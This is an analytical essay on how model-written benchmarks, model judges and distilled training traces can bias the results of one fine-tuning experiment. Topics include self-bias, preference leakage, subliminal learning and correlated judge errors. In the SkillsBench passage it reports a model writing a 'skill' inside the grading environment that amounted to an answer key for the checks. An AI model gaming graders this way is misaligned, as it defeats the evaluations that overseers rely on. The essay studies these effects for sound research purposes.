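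Chou and colleagues used only DeepSeek models to build the test, so that any favouritism would be confined to one model family. They also tried to offset it by having a smaller model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, attempt every problem ten times and discarding the problems it solved every time. DeepSeek-R1 then reviewed the remaining problems and rejected those with faulty tests.

To see whether the process tilted towards DeepSeek, they took 3,600 problems and followed five models' pass rates through the stages:

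| Model | At first | After removing easy problems | After DeepSeek-R1's review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.4% | 31.6% | 38.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 48.9% | 28.7% | 36.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 47.1% | 25.7% | 31.6% |
| o3 | 46.4% | 28.1% | 34.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 39.9% | 17.1% | 22.0% |

DeepSeek-V3, the model that wrote the problems, fell from third place to fourth. DeepSeek-R1 gained the most from its own review, 7.5 points, but Gemini gained about 7 and o3 6.8. Chou and colleagues conclude that their process may favour DeepSeek models but that the effect "is minimal".

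The table supports that conclusion for the two filters. It is little help in judging the effect of writing the problems, because even the first column's scores are on problems DeepSeek-V3 wrote. If writing them raised its score by three points, the 47.1% already includes those points, and comparing one column with the next can't reveal them. Claude Opus 4 came first on the full leaderboard, which is somewhat reassuring, but DeepSeek-V3 could have had an advantage and still lost.

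### Why other studies find little self-bias

Several newer studies find small effects or none. In *BenchBench*, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) had eight models write computer science questions, then compared each model family's scores on its own questions with its scores on the rest. GPT models scored 2.6 percentage points higher on their own family's questions and Gemini models 1.8 points higher, while Qwen models scored 3.1 points lower. Claude did worst on its own questions, scoring 79.0% compared with 88.1% on the rest.

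Zheng and colleagues point out that Claude may have written harder questions. Among the questions with a checkable answer, the whole panel scored about three points lower on Claude's than it averaged on the other writers'. That difference would explain perhaps a third of the nine-point gap.

These results don't necessarily conflict with *SILENCER*. A separate model had screened the *BenchBench* questions for ambiguity and wrong answers, and the team dropped the ones that failed. Two people who later checked 146 questions found serious flaws in only five. If wrong answers are the main source of self-bias, screening them out should remove most of it.

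How a study defines bias also matters. *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026) tests whether models can spot anomalies in a text. For each generator's test, it subtracts the other families' average accuracy from that of the generator's own family. The differences are near zero for GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama, but they reflect ability as well as favouritism. If Llama models are generally ten points weaker than the others and gain ten points on their own test, the difference is zero. For the same reason, the finding that no family came first on its own test is only weak evidence against favouritism.

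*MultivationBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about motives in stories, shows how to separate bias from ability. Models from the generator's families led the others by 5.88 points overall, but their lead was not unusually large on the tasks a model had written. The lead therefore probably came from greater ability rather than bias.

*DevBench* (2026) reports the most convincing negative result. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 each wrote 684 programming tasks. A regression tested whether models did better on tasks from their own developer, after allowing for each model's ability and for differences between the three sets. It showed no systematic favouritism, and the models ranked in nearly the same order on all three sets, with correlations of at least 0.91. People had also reviewed the tasks. This is good evidence that a carefully checked programming test can avoid the bias, but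 it doesn't show whether tests of other kinds can.

Another way to avoid wrong stored answers is to choose the answer before the model writes anything. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this to test how well models judge conversations. A program picks a type of flaw and a turn, and the generator writes two conversations about the same document, one of which has that flaw at that turn. A judge has to identify the worse conversation, the turn and the type of flaw. A separate model checks that the flaw is where it should be, but a human audit still found unreliable labels among the hardest items, which the team removes from the final test. The generator also still chooses the wording.

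Some teams now limit what the generator contributes. *SOMA* (2026), which tests understanding of human movement in video, used Gemini 2.5 Flash to fill in fixed question templates and used fixed rules to derive the answers from human annotations. The model therefore has little influence on the style of the questions and can introduce almost no mistakes. Coverage then depends on the people who designed the templates and labelled the videos.

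### From the generator's score to a student's score

The studies that measure self-bias compare the generator, or models from its family, with other models. In Strozzi's experiment, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the test but never took it. The relevant scores are those of Qwen students that had learned from 353 of Claude's worked answers. A bias of 0.103 in a generator's own relative score therefore measures something different from a student's Δ-lift and can't be subtracted from it.

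Benchmark self-bias could affect the Δ-lift only if the student picked up the generator's advantage during training and that advantage helped more with the procedure in the prompt than without it. How plausible this is depends on the route.

Wrong answers were the largest source of bias in *SILENCER*, but they are probably not the main worry here, because the student would have to learn Opus's mistakes from the training tasks and repeat them on different test tasks. The filtering could make this easier if Opus graded its training solutions against its stored answers. When a stored answer was wrong, a solution that repeated the mistake would pass and a correct one would fail.

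Claude Haiku 4.5's results put a rough limit on the damage, however. Haiku had no training on Opus's traces for this study, and it passed 191 of the 200 test tasks without a procedure. If the verdicts followed the stored answers, only the nine tasks it failed can have a wrong answer that Haiku didn't also give. Those nine could produce the 2B student's lift of eight tasks, but only if nearly all of them had wrong answers and the student learned to repeat the mistakes only when it had the procedure. Haiku is also an Anthropic model, though, so it may share some of Opus's mistakes, and this limit doesn't count those.

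Style could carry over more easily, because the students read hundreds of tasks in Opus's wording. But familiar wording should help with or without a procedure, so most of the benefit would cancel out when the two are compared. Students might also absorb a generator's style of reasoning, but that concerns the traces more than the test.

Coverage is the strongest candidate. The training and test tasks come from the same batch, so any kind of fallacy or spatial puzzle that Opus left out is missing from both. As in the earlier example of tidy and untidy tasks, the students could have learned to use procedures only on the kinds of task that Opus included.

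None of the studies in this section tests this step, which would require training a student on the generator's text and comparing its gains on that generator's test with its gains on someone else's. Chou and colleagues suspect that family bias is already becoming harder to measure because models are increasingly trained on other families' outputs, but they don't measure this effect.

There would be evidence of carry-over if a student improved more on its own generator's tasks than on another author's tasks for the same skills, and if this difference were larger than it is for a student of another generator. Evidence of carry-over in the Δ-lift would also require the extra improvement to be greater with the procedure than without it.

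## When the model writes the procedures and the training examples

In Strozzi's experiment, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the test tasks, the procedures included in the prompts, and the traces that the students imitated. It also decided which traces to keep. Any of these jobs could affect the Δ-lift.

### Procedures and tasks made to fit each other

Opus first turned the 40 skills into procedures, then wrote 15 tasks for each. Strozzi notes that many of the tasks contain traps for a model that skips steps. Suppose a procedure for spotting false dilemmas includes a step where the model looks for options the speaker left out. An author with that step in mind will tend to write a passage where the missing option is obvious, and a student that follows the step will find it. The experiment would then partly measure how well Opus had matched its tasks to its own instructions.

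Strozzi accepts that this narrows his result but doesn't think it makes the result circular, because the student still has to carry out the steps correctly. With the procedures in the prompt, the untrained 0.8B student passed 15 fewer tasks and the untrained 4B student passed two fewer, which would be strange if the procedures revealed the answers. A drop of two tasks could easily be noise, so the support for his argument comes mostly from the 0.8B student.

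It rules out the crudest kind of circularity but not a milder kind. A procedure makes the prompt longer and gives a weak model more steps to get wrong, so it can do harm even when it fits the task perfectly. What matters for the Δ-lift is how training changes the benefit and the harm. After training, the 0.8B student passed only one fewer task with the procedures than without them, which makes its lift 14 tasks. Here are two invented accounts of that number:

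| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| **Account 1:** passes gained from the fit | 10 | 10 |
| Passes lost to the extra steps | 25 | 11 |
| Net effect of the procedure | −15 | −1 |
| **Account 2:** passes gained from the fit | 0 | 14 |
| Passes lost to the extra steps | 15 | 15 |
| Net effect of the procedure | −15 | −1 |

In the first account, the student has got better at following steps and would probably show a similar gain with another author's procedures. In the second, it has only learned to exploit the match between Opus's procedures and Opus's tasks. The drop before training is the same in both accounts, so we can't use it to decide between them.

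SkillsBench, the benchmark whose format Strozzi borrowed, shows that instructions can fit a task well and still hurt performance. Li and colleagues accept a task only if it is much easier with its package of human-written instructions, which they call a skill. Even so, the skills lowered the average pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks. Some skills led the agent to use an unnecessarily heavy method, and others replaced a simpler approach that worked better. Strozzi explains the dip at 4B similarly.

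Strozzi's results for individual skills narrow the question for the trained 4B student. Without the procedure, it passed all five test tasks in 29 of the 40 skills, so the procedure couldn't help there. All 16 of its failures were in the other 11 skills, and with the procedure it passed 14 of those 16 tasks. Strozzi has published his logs, so anyone could compare those 14 tasks with their procedures in an afternoon and count how often a step points directly to a planted clue. That wouldn't fully explain the lift, which also depends on the untrained student, but it would show how much of the final Δ of +0.065 depends on the fit.

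### Procedures by people and by models

SkillsBench was designed to keep procedures and tasks apart. Contributors supply skills from public collections or their own earlier work, and the task instructions never specify which skill to use. Automatic checks reject a skill that contains a task's file names, special numbers or expected outputs. A program grades every result, so no model acts as judge. Across 18 combinations of a model and an agent program, the human-curated skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%.

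For three of the combinations, Li and colleagues also had the agent write its own skills. One session read the task and wrote the skills, and a fresh session then tried to solve the task with them:

| Agent and model | No skill | Self-written skill | Human-curated skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

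The first row concerns the model that wrote Strozzi's procedures. It looks bad for him, but much of the deficit has little to do with the quality of the writing. When the SkillsBench team read a sample of the runs, 10 of the 12 from Codex and Gemini CLI showed no sign that the agent had opened the skill. In Claude Code, writing the skill sometimes used up the time the agent needed for the task.

Some self-written skills were wrong. One gave the coordinates in a 3D scan as millimetres, and the agent followed it and submitted a mass off by a factor of 1,000. The human-written skill warned against that assumption. Even this example is less clear, though, because ten days later the maintainers changed the test to accept the millimetre reading as well.

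The clearest success for a self-written skill is more worrying for anyone who uses one model for several jobs. Opus 4.7 passed a web page repair task with its own skill and failed with the human one. It had written its skill inside the grading environment, and the skill listed the faulty components and every identifier that the grading program checked for, so it was in effect an answer key for that task. Strozzi's order of work prevents this, since Opus wrote the procedures before the tasks existed. The risk in his case is that the procedures influenced the tasks.

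The human-curated skills also had an advantage that the table doesn't show. The team chose them from the top quarter by quality, and reviewers rejected tasks on which the skills made no measurable difference. Nobody selected tasks to suit the self-written skills. The gain of about 18 points for Opus therefore comes from tasks selected partly because the human-curated skills helped.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, reports figures from an earlier version of SkillsBench, in which human-curated skills added 16.2 points and skills that models wrote themselves subtracted only 1.3. The gain from human-curated skills has barely changed since then, but the loss from self-written ones is now 8.1 to 11.5 points. The models and the set-up also changed, so I wouldn't treat either figure as a stable measure of how well models write procedures.

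Models do much better when they can test what they write. In *Skill∞*, Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had an agent read the records of failed runs, revise the skill and submit each revision to a separate reviewer. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna did all the work, the revised skills scored 60.7% on 83 SkillsBench tasks, compared with 56.4% for the human-curated ones. So a procedure isn't bad just because a model wrote it. But the agent practised on material prepared for these tasks, so the score may partly reflect a close fit to that kind of task.

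Strozzi's students also never had to find the right procedure, because the prompt always contained it. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) measured how much this helps. It first forced agents to load the right SkillsBench skills, then let them decide whether to load them, and then added irrelevant skills to the choice. Pass rates fell substantially across these conditions, although the right skills were always available. Strozzi's Δ is best read as the value of a procedure when someone has already picked the correct one.

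### Preference leakage from the traces to the judge

A procedure only changes the prompt, but a trace changes the student. Traces can therefore cause preference leakage, a judge's bias towards students that learned from its own text. *Preference Leakage* measures this effect. (Its authors, Li and colleagues, are a different group from the SkillsBench team.)

The researchers took 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection of instructions, and had three models answer all of them: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. They then fine-tuned two students, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, separately on each set of answers. Both students started from versions that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, because that training often uses text from other models. Finally, the three generators served as judges, comparing the students' answers in pairs on two public tests, Arena-Hard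 and AlpacaEval 2.0.

The preference leakage score compares two students, A and B. Write *a* for A's win rate when its own generator is the judge and *a*′ for its win rate when B's generator is the judge. Define *b* and *b*′ in the same way for B, with B's generator first. The score is:

score = ½ × [(*a* − *ā*)/*ā* + (*b* − *b̄*)/*b̄*]

Here *ā* is the average of *a* and *a*′, and *b̄* is the average of *b* and *b*′. The appendix gives the win rates for two Mistral students on AlpacaEval 2.0:

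| Judge | GPT-4o's student wins | Gemini's student wins |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.1% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 36.8% | 63.2% |

For GPT-4o's student, the average is (55.1 + 36.8)/2 = 45.95. GPT-4o's verdict is 9.15 points higher, which is 19.9% of the average. For Gemini's student, the average is 54.05, and 9.15 points is 16.9% of it. The mean of the two percentages is 18.4%.

That number has a simple meaning. When there are no ties, B wins whenever A loses, and the formula reduces to:

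score = (*a* − *a*′) / [4*ā*(1 − *ā*)]

If the two students are about equally good, *ā* is close to one half and the denominator is close to 1. The score is then roughly the number of points by which the win rate moves when the judge changes, here 55.1 − 36.8 = 18.3. Changing the judge also reverses the winner in this example. If one student is much better than the other, the denominator shrinks and the score exaggerates the change in win rate.

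These are the averages over the two tests:

| Generators and judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The effects are large in both pairs with Gemini and almost absent between GPT-4o and Llama. Li and colleagues also tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored between 10% and 15% when paired with GPT-4o or Gemini and close to zero with Llama.

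A score near zero doesn't prove that the two judges are fair, because a bias they share cancels out when one replaces the other. The scores also depend on the judging prompt. Rewording the prompt raised the score for GPT-4o and Gemini on Arena-Hard from 28.7% to 38.7%, and the score for GPT-4o and Llama from −1.5% to 4.5%.

### What makes the leakage larger or smaller

Li and colleagues varied the set-up for the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini. They began with how closely the judge is related to the generator:

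| Relation between generator and judge | Score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator trained on the judge's text, new prompts | 22.3% |
| Generator trained on the judge's text, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The most surprising results are in the second and third rows, where a Mistral model first learned from GPT-4o's or Gemini's answers and then wrote the training data for a fresh Mistral student. GPT-4o and Gemini each still favoured its own second-generation student almost as strongly, although it had written none of that student's training text.

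The last row probably overstates how safe it is to use a distant relative. The judges in that row were GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, which were weaker than the others. A judge that can hardly tell two answers apart will also produce a score near zero.

Training method mattered even more. Supervised fine-tuning gave the 23.6% score, while direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a student on pairs of answers to favour the one the generator preferred, gave 5.2%. When the researchers put four of the generator's answers in the prompt without training on them, the score was −2.7%. Strozzi used supervised fine-tuning, the method with the most leakage.

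He also used small students. The score fell from 26.8% at 1B to 23.4% at 8B in the Llama 3 family, and from 31.8% at 0.6B to 25.6% at 14B in the Qwen3 family. Li and colleagues suggest that small models pick up repeated surface features, such as layout, more readily than anything deeper. But the trend is weak. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the score peaked at 35.4% at 3B, compared with 31.1% at 0.5B, and every student in the three families scored between 23% and 36%.

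The share of the generator's text in the training data had a clearer effect. The researchers replaced some of that text with human writing or other models' answers while keeping the total at 30,000 examples. The score rose with the generator's share, and they found no level below which the effect disappeared. All of Strozzi's training examples came from Opus, but he had only 353.

The type of question matters too. In the paper's data, leakage is lowest on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics, and higher on subjective ones, such as writing. One sentence in the discussion says leakage is worse for objective questions, but this looks like a slip because it contradicts both the data and the rest of the passage.

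### Judges respond to a style they can't identify

Judges seem largely unable to recognise their own students, so recognition probably doesn't explain the leakage. Li and colleagues asked each judge which of two answers came from a model trained on its text. GPT-4o was right 52.0% of the time, Gemini 44.2% and Llama 29.8%, where guessing would give 50%. When the judges saw one answer at a time, none scored above 53.2%.

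Llama's accuracy of 29.8% is well below chance, though the paper describes these results as close to random. Llama could evidently tell the two kinds of text apart but attributed them to the wrong source.

A small text classifier trained on the students' answers identified with 82.4% accuracy which of the three generators a student had learned from. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

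To find out which features the judges respond to, Li and colleagues had Qwen3 8B rewrite the students' answers and remove one kind of feature at a time. Gemini 2.0 took over from Gemini 1.5, which was no longer available:

| Version of the answers | GPT-4o and Gemini | Llama and Gemini | GPT-4o and Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.5% | 18.8% | 2.3% |
| Style removed | 9.0% | 14.6% | 3.3% |
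| Format removed | 9.8% | 14.5% | 1.9% |
| Wording changed | 11.2% | 18.2% | 2.4% |

Removing the style halved the score for GPT-4o and Gemini but reduced it by less than a quarter for Llama and Gemini. No single change eliminated the effect. The three kinds of rewriting must overlap, since a model can hardly change the style of an answer without changing its wording. In a separate test with GPT-4, paraphrasing didn't help at all, so rewriting the answers isn't a reliable fix.

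### How much of this could affect Strozzi's lifts

Strozzi's experiment had nearly everything that increases preference leakage: a judge identical to the generator, supervised fine-tuning, small students and a corpus from one source. But his tasks are a reason to expect less leakage, because most of them have a definite answer and Opus had to decide whether each answer was correct, not which of two it preferred.

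The GPT-4o and Claude pairs in *Preference Leakage* scored 10.4% and 11.7%, so judges from these two families have had different preferences before. Yet his second judge, GPT-5.4, never gave the trained students a pass rate more than one percentage point below Opus's. Both models are newer than the ones Li and colleagues tested, and their preferences may have converged since, but preference leakage is still unlikely to explain gains of four to seven points.

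The traces could also bias the result without any help from the judge, if they teach habits that work only on Opus's tasks.

### Subliminal learning

The dolphin experiment by Gisler and colleagues was a case of subliminal learning, in which a trait passes from one model to another through unrelated text. Cloud and colleagues first reported the effect in 2025. In their experiment, as Nief and colleagues describe it, a teacher model received an instruction such as "You are obsessed with cats" and then continued lists of numbers. A student trained only on those numbers sometimes also showed a preference for cats. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models and also showed it in Qwen 2.5 7B.

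The standard explanation requires the teacher and the student to start from the same parameters. Suppose both start at θ₀ and the teacher's new trait moves it a small distance *d*, to θ₀ + *d*. The student now learns to copy the teacher's output on some input, which may be a list of numbers. For small changes, the difference between their outputs is about *Jd*, where the matrix *J* records how the output responds to each parameter. If training reduces the squared difference, one step moves the student by:

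step = η*J*ᵀ*Jd*

Here η is the size of the step. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own movement is:

*d*ᵀ(η*J*ᵀ*Jd*) = η‖*Jd*‖²

A squared length can't be negative, so on the trait the student either moves towards the teacher or stays where it is, whatever the input was about. If the student starts from different parameters, *d* is no longer a small step from a common point, and the argument fails.

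Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3.5 come from different developers and have no known common starting point, so this route seems unlikely for Strozzi's students. Experiments with other unrelated models mostly support this. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested preferences for three animals between Qwen and OLMo, a family of open models. It trained Qwen students on numbers from OLMo teachers, and OLMo students on numbers from Qwen teachers. Five of the six students named the teacher's favored animal about as often as an untrained model did, or less often. The sixth, an OLMo student whose Qwen teacher favored dogs, named dogs 13.2% of the time, up from 11.9%. The paper's explanation is that the student learns a particular direction in the model's internal activity, and such directions don't carry over from one model to another.

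A larger set of experiments in October 2026 weakened this conclusion. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained thousands of small students and compared each one's probability of naming the teacher's animal with that of control students:

| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
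| Pythia, same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo, in either direction | 14% | 2.5 points |

In the last row, chance alone would rarely have produced more than about 4%. So traits can pass between unrelated models, but they usually don't, and the effect is small when they do. The medians cover only successful runs, so the typical effect across all runs is even smaller.

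Tang and colleagues also found that part of the signal was simple. They replaced the teacher's number lists with numbers drawn at random, keeping only how often each number had appeared. In the Pythia models, these lists still passed on 40% to 92% of the preference. In OLMo, the share was only 5% to 36%, so the rest must depend on something less obvious. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes one candidate, divergence tokens, which are the few positions in a text where teachers with different traits would have written different tokens. Leaving them out of training mostly stops the transfer.

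There are three reasons not to dismiss the possibility for Strozzi's students. First, his traces are ordinary prose, and *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports that prose can carry a trait between different architectures where lists of numbers mostly failed. Second, the effect depends on the student's model family. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) found a much larger effect in Qwen than in Gemma and essentially none in Ministral. Third, Strozzi trained with LoRA, which Nief and colleagues consider responsible for the effect. Tang and colleagues dispute this because they produced the effect in a small Pythia model by training all its parameters.

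Still, a trait would change a Δ-lift only if it helped the student on Opus's tasks and helped more when the prompt contained a procedure. A student that had secretly acquired Opus's favourite animal, for example, would pass the same tasks as before. Opus's traces openly demonstrate, 353 times, how to apply its procedures to its tasks, so a student could become good at this without any hidden signal.

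### When the judge chooses the training examples

Opus kept 353 of its own 400 solutions to the training tasks. Filtering like this usually improves a corpus, but how much depends on two rates: the share of correct traces that the judge passes, *t*, and the share of wrong ones that it passes, *f*. The filter changes the odds that a trace is correct as follows:

odds after = odds before × *t*/*f*

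Suppose 360 of the 400 traces were correct and 40 were wrong. A judge that passes 342 of the correct traces and 11 of the wrong ones keeps 353, of which 3% are wrong. A judge that passes 324 correct and 29 wrong also keeps 353, but 8% of those are wrong. The number of traces kept therefore doesn't show which judge filtered them. When a model grades its own work, *f* is likely to be high, because the misunderstanding that caused a mistake can also keep the model from noticing it.

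The mistakes that survive are also a biased sample. Suppose 30 of the 40 wrong traces contain unrelated slips and the other ten repeat one misreading of what counts as equivocation. If the judge catches all the slips but misses the misreading, the share of wrong traces falls from 10% to under 3%. But every remaining wrong trace contains the same mistake, and a student is more likely to learn a consistent mistake than 30 unrelated ones. If the same judge later grades the test, it will pass that mistake again.

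Repeated filtering can make this worse. Suppose a judge passes only 80% of correct traces but every wrong trace that has a certain polished layout. If 10% of the traces are wrong but polished in this way, they make up about 12% after one round. If each new model reproduces the mixture it was trained on and the judge filters its output, the share reaches 25% after five rounds. When *f* is lower than *t* for every kind of mistake, the same process improves the corpus each time. Strozzi filtered only once, so this growth doesn't apply to his study.

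A judge can also pass on its preferences just by choosing between answers. In the DPO runs in *Preference Leakage*, the generators only chose between existing answers, yet the score was still 5.2%. That is less than a quarter of the score for supervised fine-tuning on the generators' own text. The training method also changed, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of how much weaker the effect of choosing is. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) better isolates the effect of choosing. A neutral model writes several answers and a biased judge ranks them. One student then trains on the answers the judge ranked highest, and another trains on those it ranked lower.

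### A test-writing system that learned from its judge

*The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger corpus steered by a judge's verdicts. The system writes English questions for American schools. A model drafts a question and then attacks its own draft, and a commercial model judge scores the result. The system stores accepted and rejected questions as examples for later prompts, and it has collected 44,844 rules from the judge's comments. In the final run, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 9,074 questions, and the judge passed 97.8% of them.

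Chen and colleagues then gave 390 questions to three judges from other companies. They included extra failures in the sample because the original judge had rejected so few. Each outside judge agreed with the original on 77% to 79% of the sample. After adjustment for how rare failures are in the real output, Cohen's kappa was only about 0.13. Kappa tends to be low when nearly everything passes, and two of the three pairs of outside judges agreed no better than that, so the low kappa is not evidence that the original judge was worse than the others.

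The type of question is more revealing. These are the shares that each judge accepted from 100 questions of each type:

| Judge | Multiple choice | Fill in the blank |
|---|---|---|
| Original judge | 98% | 96% |
| Qwen3-235B | 100% | 99% |
| GPT-5.1 | 97% | 87% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96% | 67% |

GPT-5.1 and Gemini both rejected 9.9% of the fill-in-the-blank questions that the original judge had passed. The most common reason they gave was that the stored answers left out other correct words, so a pupil who wrote one of those words would lose the mark. The original judge, which had checked thousands of questions, seems prone to missing this flaw. Qwen3-235B would not have exposed the problem, since it accepted almost everything.

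The parallel with Strozzi's filter is loose because the judge was a separate system from the models that wrote the questions, and its verdicts changed those models' prompts, not their parameters. Chen and colleagues don't compare the blind spot before and after the feedback began, so they can't tell whether the feedback enlarged it or only failed to remove it.

They tried to make a cheaper copy of the judge by training a 14B Qwen model on about 40,000 verdicts. The first version agreed with the original 93.4% of the time, but a program that passed every question would have agreed 93.3% of the time, because the original had passed that share. The copy caught only 8.3% of the questions that the original had failed. Later versions caught up to 63.1%, but by then only about one rejection in seven was right.

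Researchers can still filter with model judges. The University of New Hampshire article on judges as system components notes that search systems built around a model judge also improve by human standards. It argues against using that judge again for the final score. If someone defined the relevant documents as the top 20 results from one search method, that method would get a perfect score even if its results were poor. A student model trained on examples Opus approved and then graded by Opus has a milder form of the same advantage.

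In Strozzi's case, Opus passed 88% of its own solutions to the training tasks, written with the procedures in view. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, later used the procedures to pass 98.5% of the test tasks, which came from the same batch. It would be odd for Opus to be so much worse at its own tasks. The filter may have rejected sound solutions because they lacked the required "ANSWER:" line, as the early grading program did with Haiku's. If so, it selected for layout more than for good reasoning. The 47 rejected traces would show whether this happened.

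## What a third model family or human raters would add to the verdicts

Strozzi suggests two ways to extend GPT-5.4's check. A judge from a third family, such as Gemini or Llama 3.3 70B, could grade a sample of 200 episodes for about $5 to $10, or human raters could do it for about $50 to $100. Either would improve the estimate of judging-stage bias. Unless the human raters also examined the tasks, neither would reduce the uncertainty about corpus-stage bias, because it cancels out when two judges grade the same answers.

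Model judges cost so little that there is little reason to grade only a sample. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) paid $290.50 for 267,246 verdicts on product listings, about a tenth of a cent each. A frontier judge costs more, but at Strozzi's price of 2.5 to 5 cents per verdict, grading all 2,800 episodes would still cost just $70 to $140.

### How many judges three judges are worth

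Suppose *k* judges grade the same answers, and the error of each has variance σ². If their errors are independent, the average error has variance σ²/*k*. If the average correlation between two judges' errors is φ, the variance is larger:

(σ²/*k*) × [1 + (*k* − 1)φ]

The effective number of judges is the number of independent judges whose average would vary by the same amount:

effective number = *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)φ]

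Three judges count as three when φ is 0 and as one when φ is 1. Adding more judges can't raise the effective number above 1/φ.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured φ, the correlation between two judges' errors, for nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A verdict counted as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators. The average φ was 0.391. At that level, two judges who are each wrong on 10% of answers would both be wrong on about 4.5% (0.01 + 0.391 × 0.09), compared with 1% if their errors were independent.

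At this φ, the formula gives:

| Judges | Effective number |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.44 |
| 3 | 1.68 |
| 5 | 1.95 |
| 9 | 2.18 |
| No limit | 2.56 |

A third judge beside Opus and GPT-5.4 would therefore add about a quarter of an independent judge.

Kohli's nine models all got the same 51 of the 1,000 items wrong. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. When all nine gave the same label, it was wrong 9.1% of the time. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model, and more elaborate ways of combining the votes barely helped.

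Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so part of this may reflect ambiguous sentences. Ambiguity can't explain all of it, because φ was 0.44 on RewardBench, a set of paired answers with a fixed correct choice.

### Different companies, similar mistakes

Choosing judges from different companies helped little in Kohli's panel. The average φ was about 0.44 for two models from the same company and 0.39 for two from different companies. The three most correlated pairs all came from different companies: Claude and Gemini (0.60), GPT-4o and Claude (0.59), and Mistral and DeepSeek (0.56). This is a problem for Strozzi's first suggestion, which would leave him with Claude, GPT and Gemini.

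Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same with newer models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the right answer in 91% to 93% of 400 RewardBench pairs, but their errors were correlated, with an average φ of 0.56. All three chose the wrong answer on the same pair 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

*SynthAVE* is more encouraging. Scarinci and colleagues at Amazon had seven models from different families check whether a product's description supported a stated attribute, such as the colour silver. They ran each model with three different prompts, making 21 judges. The average φ was 0.34 across families and 0.53 within a family, which here means the same model with two different prompts. The effective number for all 21 judges was about 2.6.

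| Judges | Average φ | Effective number of two | Effective number of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli: all nine models | 0.39 | 1.44 | 1.68 |
| Kohli: Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini | 0.57 | 1.27 | 1.40 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT, Claude and Grok | 0.56 | 1.28 | 1.41 |
| *SynthAVE*: different families | 0.34 | 1.49 | 1.79 |
| *SynthAVE*: one model, different prompts | 0.53 | 1.31 | 1.46 |

Three model families with one prompt each were right on 91.8% of the listings, compared with 89.9% for one family with three prompts. The full panel was right on about 95%, and its best member on 92.1%. The team accepted 88.9% of the reference labels without human review when the panel agreed with the generator, which inflates the panel's measured accuracy. Even so, adding a family improved accuracy more than adding a prompt.

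The effective number is only a rough guide, and Hossain and colleagues warn that it doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be. They also found that when errors concentrate in a small group of judges, the average correlation can fall while the majority vote becomes less reliable. Shared errors, like a single judge's errors, change a Δ-lift only if they favour one side of the comparison.

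### How many shared mistakes an agreement rate can hide

Opus and GPT-5.4 disagreed on 27 of the untrained 4B student's 400 answers. With pass-or-fail verdicts, two judges disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong. If each is wrong on a share *e* of the answers, then:

share of disagreements = 2*e*(1 − *e*)(1 − φ)

Strozzi's data fix the left side at 6.75% but don't reveal φ. Solving for *e* at three possible values gives very different pictures of the same 27 disagreements:

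| φ | Answers each judge gets wrong | Answers both get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 0 or 1 |
| 0.391 | 24 | 10 |
| 0.56 | 33 | 20 |

If all 20 shared errors in the last row were wrong passes in the same condition, Δ would be off by 20/200, or 10 points. The errors would probably be spread more evenly, and φ may be different on Strozzi's tasks. But a third judge with the same blind spots would not correct most of the shared errors.

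### Choosing and using a third judge

Llama 3.3 70B might add more independence than Gemini would. Hossain and colleagues found a φ of only 0.07 between frontier models and small open ones. If Llama's errors had that same φ with those of Opus and of GPT-5.4, and those two had a φ of 0.56 with each other, the average would be (0.56 + 0.07 + 0.07)/3 = 0.23 and the effective number would be 2.05.

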